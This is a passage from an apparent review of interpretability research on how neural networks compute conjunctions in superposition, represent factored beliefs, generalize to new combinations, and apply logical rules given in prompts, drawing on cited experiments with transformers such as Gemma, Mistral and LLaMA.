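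With these corrections, a network of width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) and 2L layers can compute a circuit with L steps and m features at each step, though it may fail on a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is a proof sketch and that the supporting material is a draft.

### Storing features is cheaper than computing them

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower limit on how many neurons a network needs to compute a chosen list of m′ conjunctions when its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Their proof counts the possible lists. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of 1,000 conjunctions, chosen from the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, by changing only its parameters. Each list needs a different parameter setting, so the parameters must hold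 at least 18,900 bits.

In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons that feeds another of the same size has about n² weights. If the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, n must therefore be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n conjunctions. This limit holds for any activation function, even if the network gets some of the inputs wrong. Storing m′ sparse features takes only on the order of log m′ dimensions.

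Shi and colleagues explain that the limit is compatible with universal AND, which produces about m²/2 conjunctions from far fewer than m neurons. Universal AND is one fixed task, so its parameters don't have to encode which list of conjunctions to compute. The readouts determine which conjunction a later layer receives, and the neuron count doesn't include them. The lower limit applies to an architecture that must handle every list, and a network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons.

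Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches their limit, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. Its outputs are exact after a cutoff is applied, so copies of it can run one after another without accumulating errors. The network assigns a random set of neurons to each required AND and connects both inputs to that set. The earlier construction instead assigns a random set to each input and uses the neurons shared by two inputs' sets to compute their AND.

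Assigning a set of neurons to each output avoids using capacity on unneeded conjunctions. It works badly for an input that appears in very many conjunctions, because that input would activate too many neurons. Adler and Shavit therefore treat an input separately if it appears in more than m′^(1/4) conjunctions, which is ten when m′ is 10,000.

The basic proof allows only two active inputs. Allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons needed by about v2ᵛ log m, and v2ᵛ is 10,240 when v is ten. Some limit on the number of active inputs is probably unavoidable, because without one, a single layer that computed m′ conjunctions with far fewer than m′ neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a common assumption in the theory of computation.

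### The dense circuit that training finds

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND, typically with 100 inputs (4,950 pairs), 1,000 neurons and exactly three active inputs in each example. Pairs with no active inputs are by far the most common, so Newgas weighted the errors to make pairs with zero, one and two active inputs count equally.

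The networks learned the task without using sparse subsets. Every neuron read every input, with one of two weights and no visible pattern. Typical values were u = 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and l = −0.25 for the rest. For any pair a and b, this divides the neurons into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

| Class | Weights on a and b | Neither active | Only a active | Only b active | Both active |
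|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u and u | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | u and l | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | l and u | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | l and l | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout in the bottom row is exactly AND. As in the random network, it adds the neurons whose two weights agree and subtracts those whose weights differ.

If p is the share of weights equal to u, the four classes make up p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)² of the neurons. With p = 0.75, these shares are about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%. The paper gives the share of class C as p(1 − p) instead of (1 − p)², but this must be a mistake, because the four shares would then add up to 1.125. Since class C is so small, each of its neurons needs about nine times the readout weight of a neuron in class A.

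A third active input adds 0.1 or −0.25 to each neuron's sum. If a or b is off, the average readout doesn't change, because the classes still cancel. If both are on, the average rises from 1 to 1.05. The remaining error is random variation among neurons, which shrinks as more neurons are averaged.

### Why the dense circuit wins when few inputs are active

Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout grows like s²/d in the dense circuit and like s/(√d (log m)²) in the sparse construction. The dense circuit therefore has less noise when s is below about √d/(log m)², apart from constants. In the earlier sparse example, only 100 of the 10,000 neurons took part in reading a given pair, whereas a dense network would use all of them. Each neuron in the dense network is noisier because it responds to every active input, but when few inputs are active, the extra averaging more than makes up for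 this.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, also favors dense circuits. For example, the total penalty on 100 weights of 0.01 is a hundredth of the penalty on a single weight of 1.

The variance estimate relies on several approximations and describes how the two designs scale in large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse construction gives p = 0.67 with natural logarithms, which isn't sparse. But the networks also remained dense when they had enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own, so training on this task seems to lead to widely spread computations even when neurons aren't scarce.

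Random weights already provide much of this circuit. Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readouts, which followed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

With about ten or more active inputs, the networks began to reach worse solutions, particularly if they had no more neurons than inputs. In some, the first layer stayed at its random starting values. Others had too much interference to compute AND and instead gave a scaled sum, roughly 0.4(a + b), which is 0, 0.4 or 0.8 when zero, one or two of the features are active. The number 0.4 follows from the weighting of the errors. For a readout α(a + b), the squared errors in these three cases are 0, α² and (2α − 1)², and their sum is lowest at α = 0.4.

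### Other tasks and losses

Training can also produce sparse codes. One example comes from a dispute over whether a network with 50 ReLU neurons computed the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces the network's apparent success to its training targets, which accidentally mixed the inputs. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that handled 50 inputs and ignored the other 50.

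Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the loss. The network still ignored half of the inputs when trained on squared errors, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the errors. Doubling an error multiplies its square by 4 but its fourth power by 16, so the fourth-power loss penalizes the large errors from ignoring an input much more heavily.

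In the second network, each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. To test this code, the researchers moved one input's activations to another input's neurons. When the two inputs used the same number of neurons, this always made the second input's output the largest. The code resembles the random subsets for universal AND, although this network transforms inputs one at a time rather than combining them. Borobia and colleagues also found that, in small networks, training on squared errors gave codes with 19 to 32 times the minimum possible interference, while training on fourth powers of the errors almost reached the minimum.

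Small networks trained on a particular list of conjunctions seem to behave more like Adler and Shavit's construction than like the dense circuit. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes the technique of giving both inputs of an AND the same set of neurons, and Shi and colleagues report that the study found signs of it in the learned weights. The difference may arise because training on universal AND rewards a network for computing the AND of every pair, whereas a fixed list lets it concentrate on a few.

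### Evidence from language models

So far there is little evidence that language models use any of these designs. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small, small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output. Layers that round away errors would have this effect, but Hänni and colleagues cite the experiment only as weak evidence. They also expect a model that relies heavily on superposition to spread most features over many neurons. In the Pythia models, however, three neurons were enough to distinguish "social security" from nearly every other phrase.

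The theory also leaves out much of what language models do. Its constructions use features that are either on or off, while real features may vary in strength, and it isn't clear how many are sparse. The constructions also use ReLU neurons, while most current language models use gated ones.

If a language model used a dense circuit like the one Newgas found, removing any one neuron would hardly affect a given conjunction, and a search for a few responsible neurons would fail. In Llama, however, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, so not everything in a language model works this way.

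## Separate or joint codes for features that occur together

The networks for universal AND start from separate features and compute their conjunctions, but a model could also store each combination directly. Suppose a model tracks whether a text is in French or English and whether it is formal or informal, and the text so far leaves both uncertain. A factored representation holds the probability of French and the probability of formal, each in its own part of the residual stream, while a joint representation holds the probability of each of the four combinations.

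Because the four probabilities sum to one, the joint representation varies in three dimensions, while the factored one varies in two. The extra dimension represents how the two variables are linked. In both rows of this table, French and formal each have a probability of 0.5, so the factored representation is the same for both rows.

| Link between the variables | French, formal | French, informal | English, formal | English, informal |
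|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Formal exactly when French | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Beliefs about n variables with d values each vary in n(d − 1) dimensions if factored and dⁿ − 1 if joint. With three values each, five variables give 10 dimensions if factored and 242 if joint, while ten variables give 20 and 59,048.

### When separate beliefs are enough

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, worked out when the cheaper code loses nothing. They describe the source of a text as a hidden state that changes at each step and emits a token. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x and moving to a new state, for every old and new state. A row vector η holds the current belief about the state. After token x, the belief becomes

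η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x.

A source with N parts is conditionally independent, in their definition, if every one of these matrices is a product with one factor per part:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾.

The symbol ⊗ means that the entry for a combination of states is the product of the entries for the separate parts. A belief can have the same form, η₁ ⊗ η₂ ⊗ … ⊗ η_N, and is then a product state. For two parts, multiplying the belief by the matrix gives

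(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾) = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ η₂T₂⁽ˣ⁾.

A product state therefore stays a product state after every token. The model can update its belief about each part separately, and the factored representation is as good as the joint one.

The definition still allows one part to influence another through what it emits, because the token reveals what was emitted. It isn't met when a token can be right or wrong about several parts at once. Suppose two hidden switches are each on or off with equal probability. A token reports both positions, but half of the time noise replaces it with one of the four possible reports at random. After the report "on, on", the probability that both switches are on is 0.625, and the other three combinations have 0.125 each. Each switch alone is on with probability 0.75. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives 0.5625 for both on and 0.0625 for both off, which is half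 the true value. Separate beliefs can't record that the report was either genuine, and right about both switches, or noise, and uninformative about both.

### What the transformers learned

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from five hidden processes running side by side. Three of these are Mess3 processes, which have three states each. In the basic version, a Mess3 process keeps its state with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits one of three symbols, which matches the resulting state with probability 0.6. The other two, called Bloch Walks, each emit one of four symbols. No finite list of states describes a Bloch Walk exactly, but beliefs about it vary in two dimensions, as they do for Mess3. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols had its own token, and nothing in a token showed that it had five parts.

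The experiments covered three regimes:

- The five processes ran independently.
- The processes formed a chain, in which each one's behavior depended on symbols from earlier ones. This still satisfies the definition of conditional independence.
- The processes ran independently, but with probability ε noise replaced the token with a random one. This violates the definition.

To measure the size of the code, the researchers counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the residual stream after the last layer. By this measure, a factored code needs 10 directions and a joint code about 135. After training, the transformers used 11 for independent processes and 10 for the chain. The main models had 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a lack of space doesn't explain why the models learned a factored code.

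The researchers then varied one process at a time and kept the others' symbols fixed. The five processes took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 together, so they shared few directions. They also measured the overlap between each pair of subspaces, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for one inside the other. The overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs, but only in the first two directions of each subspace. These directions carry most of the variance and match the two dimensions in the theory. The separation begins in the embedding table, which had about 12 dimensions of appreciable size after training.

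With noise, the models first learned a factored code. At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the code shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. It stayed close to that size at noise levels up to ε = 0.05. From ε = 0.1, it slowly spread into more dimensions as the models learned the links between processes, but even at ε = 0.5 the final code was closer to factored than to joint.

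Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. But the separate beliefs may account for most of the achievable improvement in prediction, in which case training would find them first in any architecture. Simple recurrent networks also learned codes that were closer to factored than to joint, although the codes in wider networks spread over more dimensions than the theory predicts.

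Counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance can also miss a conjunction. A direction that accounts for only 1% of the variance would hardly change the count, but a later layer could still read it.

These processes are artificial, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) examines whether language models form similar structures from natural text. Natural text also comes from many sources, one at a time rather than in parallel. Ray, Riechers and Shai study this case in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*. If a text comes from one of five sources with three states each, there are 15 possible states, and beliefs about them vary in 14 dimensions. So the dimensions of alternative sources add too. Each source's part of the representation grows or shrinks with the evidence for that source, and Ray and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer's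 residual stream.

### From beliefs to logits

Factored beliefs suit an output layer that adds. If the belief is a product state and the parts are conditionally independent, the probability of a token is a product of one probability per part, so

log p(x) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N.

Each subspace can supply one term, as each expert does in a product of experts. In the chain, pₙ also depends on the symbols of earlier processes, but the candidate token x already determines those symbols, so each term still depends on only one belief.

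The network has to take a logarithm before the unembedding, which can only form weighted sums. Each pₙ is a linear function of the belief about part n, but log pₙ is not. Shai and colleagues could read the beliefs linearly after the last MLP, when only the final normalisation and the unembedding remained. The network could already have computed the logarithm by then, because the residual stream can hold both the beliefs and their logarithms, and for some processes the two are nearly interchangeable.

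In the basic Mess3 process, for example, if b is the probability that the current state is z, the next symbol is z with probability 0.26 + 0.22b. This probability is always between 0.26 and 0.48, where a straight line approximates the logarithm to within about 0.02. For the Bloch Walks in the first experiment, the probabilities can range from 0.10 to 0.40, and the best straight line is off by up to 0.12. The Bloch Walks were also the processes that spread over as many as four dimensions instead of two. The extra dimensions may represent the curvature of the logarithm, but the researchers did not test this.

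In the noisy regime, the probability of a token is a weighted sum of two terms, one for a genuine token and one for noise. The logarithm of that sum doesn't split into one term per process, so even a perfect logarithm for each part would not be enough.

### New pairs

We might expect a model with separate codes for "French" and "formal" to handle formal French even if that combination never appeared in training. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proves what one class of models does with such combinations.

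These are kernel models. A kernel model gives every training example a coefficient, and its output for a new input is the sum of the coefficients, each multiplied by that example's similarity to the input. The theorem assumes that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. For inputs with two components, let K₀, K₁ and K₂ be the similarity when they share none, one or both. A new pair (a, b) shares at most one component with any training example, so the output is

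f(a, b) = K₀C + (K₁ − K₀)(Cₐ + C_b),

where C is the sum of all the coefficients, Cₐ is the sum for examples that contain a, and C_b is the sum for examples that contain b. One part of this depends only on a, another only on b, and the rest is constant. The output for a new pair is therefore always f₁(a) + f₂(b), whatever the training labels were.

If the pair did occur in training, one training example shares both components and adds a further term, f₁₂(a, b). This term lets the model fit any training data, but it does not affect the output for new pairs. With more than two components, the output is the sum of one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

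Such a model can learn to add two numbers when each component stands for a number from −4 to 4. The right values are f₁(a) = a and f₂(b) = b, which also give the correct sum for new pairs. The model can also learn which of two items ranks higher, if f₁ is the first item's rank and f₂ is minus the second's.

It can't learn which items belong together. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. In training, A matches B, B matches C, D matches E and E matches F, while B doesn't match E. It follows that A matches C and D matches F, but that A doesn't match F and D doesn't match C. If a positive output means a match, f(A, C) and f(D, F) should be positive, and f(A, F) and f(D, C) negative. But for new pairs

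f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides equal f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). This is the same identity that prevents a + b from equaling AND.

### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

Kernel models can fail even on tasks they could solve in principle. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one such failure a memorization leak. In their addition example, training covers only pairs that include 0, and the model's internal code represents each single component twice as strongly as the pair. As a result, two thirds of the model's output for a training pair comes from the nonzero component and one third from the pair. For (3, 0), the model correctly outputs 3, of which 2 comes from the component "3" and 1 from the pair. For the new pair (3, 4), the model has learned no pair contribution, so it adds only 2 from the "3" and 2.67 from the "4" and outputs 4.67 instead of 7.

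The general formula multiplies every new sum by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of values whose pairs all appear in training, and S is the relative strength of each component's code. If the model represents only single components, S is 1/2 and m is 1. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is 0.67. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86.

The other failure is shortcut bias. In one task, a context determines which of two features decides between categories 1 and 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. In the remaining data, the answer is category 1 two thirds of the time when the first feature decides, and category 2 two thirds of the time when the second does. A model can guess from the context alone and memorize the exceptions, but this guess is always wrong on the omitted inputs.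 The models got either all or none of the omitted inputs right, depending on how strongly they represented pairs.

The theorem covers kernel models. Neural networks resemble these mainly when they are very wide or start with large weights, because their internal features then hardly change in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore also trained ordinary image networks, including vision transformers, on pictures placed side by side. A conjunction-wise sum predicted the networks' responses well. On addition, the outputs for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, but this error generally shrank with more training combinations. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance. These tests used only tasks that a conjunction-wise sum can solve, so they don't show that a trained network must fail on other tasks. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models.

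### Shared rules and separate cases

One informal proposal links generalization to how rules combine. Rules that must all hold, such as spelling rules, apply to every text, so a network can learn them from every training example, and they carry over to new texts. Alternative rules apply only to some texts, and in a network that only memorizes, each applies to a single phrase. A network could lie anywhere between these extremes, and each alternative could contain shared rules, which could contain further alternatives.

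The kernel theorem formalizes part of this idea. The terms f₁ and f₂ act as shared rules because each applies to many pairs, while f₁₂ holds a separate value for each memorized pair. A memorization leak occurs when training uses those separate values to fit part of a shared rule's effect.

"AND" is misleading here because it has two meanings. In the proposal, combining rules with AND means adding their logits. A detector for one training pair also computes an AND, but it counts as memorization because it is one entry in a list of alternatives.

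The proposal has exceptions. In the matching task, f₁ and f₂ carry over to new pairs but lead to wrong answers. The context task needs conjunctions of the context with a single feature, and these carry over correctly because they recur in new combinations with other features. A conjunction can therefore generalize if new inputs contain it.

### A rule withheld from training

A kernel model relies on similar examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested a transformer on a task where similar examples point to the wrong answer. The transformer predicted how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centered on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by ignoring the model's errors wherever that pattern occurred.

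Changing any single cell in a pattern reverses the answer, so the three patterns most similar to the withheld one all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that nearest-neighbor voting, standard kernel methods and decision trees get the withheld pattern wrong. The transformer got it right in 8 of 80 runs with 50 passes through the data. With 220 passes, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on patterns it had gotten wrong at first.

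The transformer never received the missing answer, but its training contained indirect evidence about it. The transformer predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input to the next. A wrong value for the withheld pattern therefore caused errors in later rows, and those errors counted in training. The missing answer can be worked out from two steps but not from one.

To test how much this signal mattered, Gray used a more complex rule with 32 patterns and withheld 8 of them. Accuracy on the withheld patterns averaged 96.7% with the chain of predictions but 63.1% when the model predicted only one step. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.5%. The transformer thus inferred the rule from its consequences. This is compatible with Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem, which concerns models that learn only from the answers to individual training inputs.

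Gray fitted a polynomial to the network's outputs and cited its large terms that multiply cells together as evidence that the network computes XOR. A polynomial with eight coefficients can fit any function of eight patterns exactly, so the fit confirms which answers the network gives but doesn't show how it computes them.

A second experiment by Gray tests new pairs more directly. Seven operations on whole numbers, such as a bitwise AND and a left shift, form 49 ordered pairs, and Gray trained a transformer on 48 of them. The input numbers contained clues to which two operations were used, and the model had to name both and apply them to another number. On the four withheld pairs that Gray examined in detail, the model was right 28–73% of the time if it had learned to write out the intermediate steps, and 6–33% otherwise. Kernel regression got at most 18%. The transformer could combine familiar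 operations in a new pair, though not reliably.

### What a probe for XOR can show

Researchers often look for a joint code with a probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. Probes can detect conjunctions even in random networks, so a model does not necessarily use a conjunction that a probe detects.

The 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* tested a trained model, LLaMA-2-13B, on true and false statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A probe on a middle layer detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The author had expected the probe to fail, because the XOR of these two features has no obvious use. A probe that detected "Alice" OR "not" instead would have scored only 75%, because OR and XOR differ on one of the four combinations.

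Since XOR is a + b − 2ab, a probe that can read a and b separately can read XOR whenever it can read AND, and vice versa. The discussion below the post suggests that both can be by-products of other computations. Suppose one attention head copies both features to the final position. If only one feature is present, it gets all the attention, and if both are present, each gets half. If neither is present, the head attends to a default token and adds nothing. The total amount copied, h, is 1 if at least one feature is present and 0 otherwise, so h is a OR b. If other heads supply a and b separately, a probe can compute XOR as 2h − a − b.

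The dependence between the features can be tiny. Two features give four activation vectors, for neither feature, a alone, b alone and both. If a probe can read a and b exactly and there is no noise, it can also read their XOR and AND exactly, unless the four vectors form a parallelogram. Any slight change in the code for a when b is present breaks the parallelogram.

Some of these XORs may also be useful. The word "not" reverses whether a statement is true, so a model that judges truth has to compute the XOR of whether "not" is present and whether the statement without it is true. It may also compute XORs of "not" with many other features and leave most of the results unused. Early layers may also compute many combinations in case later layers use them.

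In a control with the model's weights shuffled, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but did no better than 75% on their XOR. This suggests that training helped make the XOR readable. The shuffled network may still have contained the information, though, since a probe with only about 2,400 training examples for 5,120 dimensions could have missed a faint signal.

The result also varies between models. A commenter who tried a similar test with product reviews and a different model got over 90% on each feature but no more than 75% on their XOR. Others reported that Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at training step 16,000.

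Readable XORs are compatible with the factored codes that Shai and colleagues found. In LLaMA, "not" corresponded to the direction with the most variance and "Alice" to the direction with the third most, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth direction onward. Counting only the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance could miss such a weak signal.

Even a weak XOR can affect a probe for a single feature. Suppose feature b is absent throughout the probe's training data. There, a and "a XOR b" are identical, so the probe uses both directions. When b is present, the XOR signal reverses and works against the signal for a. If the XOR direction varies s times as much as the direction for a, and the probe weights each direction in proportion to its variation, the probe's margin shrinks by a factor of

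(1 − s²) / (1 + s²).

The probe keeps 83% of its margin at s = 0.3, but at s = 1 the two signals cancel and it performs at chance. This resembles the memorization leak, in which part of a simpler feature's effect is attributed to a conjunction. In the post, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements with it.

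### Intersections of dictionary features

Researchers can also combine the units of a sparse autoencoder into conjunctions. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask when the inputs that activate several units at once match a human concept. Each ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several are active is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

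A single unit can pick out a concept in a finite dataset only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples doesn't touch the smallest convex region around all the other examples. Several units together can do it under a weaker condition: the region around the concept's examples must contain no other example. XOR of two inputs a and b, for instance, is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line segments joining each pair cross at (½, ½), so a single unit can't compute XOR. But neither false case lies on the segment between the true ones, so two units are enough, one active when a + b is above 0.5 and the other when it is below 1.5.

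Autoencoders trained on real data partly support this. On image data, the best single ReLU unit for tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 score of 0.446, and an intersection of five units raised this to 0.768. For one-star reviews, an intersection of three units raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Requiring another unit to be active removes wrong examples but can also remove right ones. Of the 15 image classes and review ratings, 13 got their best ReLU score from an intersection of several units. However, when the comparison included autoencoders that keep only the most active units, a single unit of that type gave the best score for 12 of the 15. Whether such a unit is kept depends on how active the others are, so it can already have a complicated boundary.

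In Gemma-2-2B, short rules described 31% of the intersections between two units well. For example, the intersection of a unit for forms of "add" and a unit for sorting verbs consisted of words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Other intersections had no apparent meaning, even though their two units were often active together. No single unit matched the rule "begins with a space and a capital letter", and the closest match was an intersection of two units.

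A high score can also reflect a narrow test. A rule describing the unit for the letter "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, because the unit also responded to tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". Searching through intersections makes misleading scores more likely, since a dictionary of 4,000 units has about 8 million pairs, and some will fit a concept by chance. Even a real match shows only that two units are active on the right tokens, not that the language model uses them together.

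## Applying rules that are given in the prompt

The rules discussed so far are stored in a model's weights. A prompt can also state a new rule, or give examples from which the model must infer one. Suppose a prompt gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", then says that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the value of C. The answer is "true", because A is true. The weights can't contain this answer, since the letters could stand for anything.

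### Chaining and joint application

Rules can be combined in two ways. In chaining, one rule's output is another rule's input. If the prompt also included "C implies F", the model would have to work out C before F. In joint application, several rules constrain the same output, as the two spelling rules did.

Many logic problems require both combining premises and chaining rules. In the test used in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a rule such as "if 1 and 2 then 3" applies only once all its premises are known. Its conclusion is then added to the known facts, which other rules can use.

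Rules that apply jointly can act in parallel, and their effects can add up in the logits. When one rule depends on the result of another, the model has to apply them in sequence, because a layer can only use results from earlier layers. The number of layers therefore limits the length of the chain a model can follow when it answers immediately. Writing out its reasoning lets it follow longer chains, because it can use its earlier conclusions as input.

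### Four steps to an answer

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, open models from 2023 and 2024, on problems like the one about C. Each prompt began with a few solved examples, which led the model to write a short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C is true." The researchers studied the model just before it wrote the first letter of the proof. To choose "A", it must already have found the right rule and the right fact. When a model got an "or" problem wrong, this first letter was always wrong.

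The letter must be a premise of the queried rule, which leaves A and B, and it must be true, which leaves A and D. Only A meets both requirements, so adding two sets of scores would be enough to pick it, as with "Italy" in the Colosseum prompt. The experiments suggest that the models mostly work in steps instead.

The researchers compared two prompts that differed only in whether the question named C or E. The correct first letter is A for C and D for E. They patched components one at a time from the E prompt into the C prompt and measured how far the logits moved from A toward D on a scale from 0 to 1. A small set of attention heads had large effects. The MLPs mostly scored below 0.1, except the first, which seems to act as part of the embedding. They then patched only a head's queries, keys or values to test whether the question changed where the head attends or what it copies.

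In Gemma-2-9B, they found four groups of heads:

1. Four heads find the rule. They work at the "C" in the question and attend to the rule that ends in "C". The strongest puts over 85% of its attention on that letter.
2. Three heads move this information to the colon after "Answer", where the model will write. They attend to the same positions whichever letter the question names, and only what they copy changes.
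3. Four heads at the colon fetch the facts. One of them gives about 60% of its attention to the sentence that states the right fact.
4. Two heads decide. When the model is right, one of them gives about 80% of its attention to the correct letter.

These percentages exclude attention to the solved examples. The order of the steps is approximate, because the heads that find the rule are in layers 19 to 23 and those that move it are in layers 20 to 24.

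Other swaps tested the groups separately. Reversing the order of the two rules changes where the right rule is but not the answer. When the researchers copied only the keys of the rules from a reversed prompt, the keys used by the heads in the first group had the largest effects. In Mistral, they also exchanged the truth values of A and B. Copying the keys of the facts had a sizable effect, about 0.34, for only one set of heads, which included two that fetch facts. Copying the keys of the deciding heads did little, but copying their queries at the colon moved the answer by up to 0.28. The deciding heads therefore depend on truth values that earlier heads have brought to the colon.

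### Testing the whole circuit

Hong and colleagues tested whether these heads are enough. They asked the model about C, but from the question onward they replaced every other head's output with its output for the question about E. A score of 1 means the model prefers A to D as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it prefers D to A by the same amount.

| Heads free to respond to the question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
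|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without the heads that find the rule | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without the heads that move it | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without the heads that fetch facts | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without the heads that decide | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The whole circuit has 13 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B and 14 in Mistral, one of which has two roles. The circuit restores nearly all of the normal preference, and freezing any group of heads removes most or all of that preference.

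These numbers fit a chain better than a sum. If the four groups contributed equally and independently, freezing one would leave a score of 0.5, since three quarters of the support would favor A and one quarter would favor D. In a perfect chain, freezing any link would give −1. The main exception is the group that fetches facts, which the rest of the circuit can partly work without.

The test has two gaps. The researchers never froze the MLPs, so neurons between the heads could be doing some of the logic. The two prompts are also identical up to the question, so the test can't detect anything the model works out before then. Hong and colleagues call the models "lazy" because the circuit mostly becomes active once the question appears, but a model could have combined some rules and facts while reading them.

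*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this work to more kinds of rules and longer chains. It also finds specialized heads, but divides them into splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads.

### "And" and "or"

Replacing "or" with "and" in the example changes the first letter of the proof from A to B. Because B is false, "A and B implies C" no longer establishes C, and the proof has to cite B to show why C is undetermined. When exactly one of the two premises is true, the right first letters are:

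| Rule | A true, B false | A false, B true |
|---|---|---|
| A or B implies C | A | B |
| A and B implies C | B | A |

This is an XOR pattern, so a model can't produce it by adding one effect for the operator ("and" or "or") to another for the truth values. A model that handles both kinds of rule therefore needs a step in which the operator changes how the model uses the facts.

Hong and colleagues studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B only on "or", because both were less accurate on "and". A model that only has to handle "or" can favor true facts, and Mistral's fact-fetching heads tend to attend less to false ones. These results therefore don't show how either model handles "and".

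Gemma-2-27B solved the full problem correctly 86% of the time. It has the same four groups of heads, plus two heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the queried rule. The researchers found these two operator heads by changing only that word in the prompt. Many of the other heads that affected the answer in this test were information-moving heads or decision heads. The operator heads also had their strongest direct effects on the decision heads. This suggests that "and" and "or" share most of the circuit, and that the operator heads change which fact it selects. However, the researchers studied this model less thoroughly and did not compare separate circuits for the two operators. The larger model is also less sequential, because some of its fact-fetching heads affect the logits directly.

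They also trained a transformer with three layers of attention and no MLPs on a longer version of the problem. It reached 100% accuracy without separating the steps so cleanly. When the question concerned the rule with "and" or "or", a linear classifier trained to predict the correct first letter from the second layer's output always chose a false variable for "and" and a true one for "or". The third layer identified which variables led to the queried conclusion, and the model chose one that also had the required truth value. This model applied the two conditions together, whereas the steps in the larger models mostly form a chain.

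### Inferring a rule from examples

A prompt can also show a rule without stating it. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained small transformers on rules of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. Each sequence used one hidden pair (a, b) and listed up to 32 examples of x, y and z, and the model had to predict each z. There are 841 such rules. The researchers held some of them out of training, along with some of the input pairs (x, y), and found four outcomes:

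| Outcome | Known rule, new inputs | New rule, known inputs | New rule, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes rules and inputs | fails | fails | fails |
| Generalizes to new inputs only | succeeds | fails | fails |
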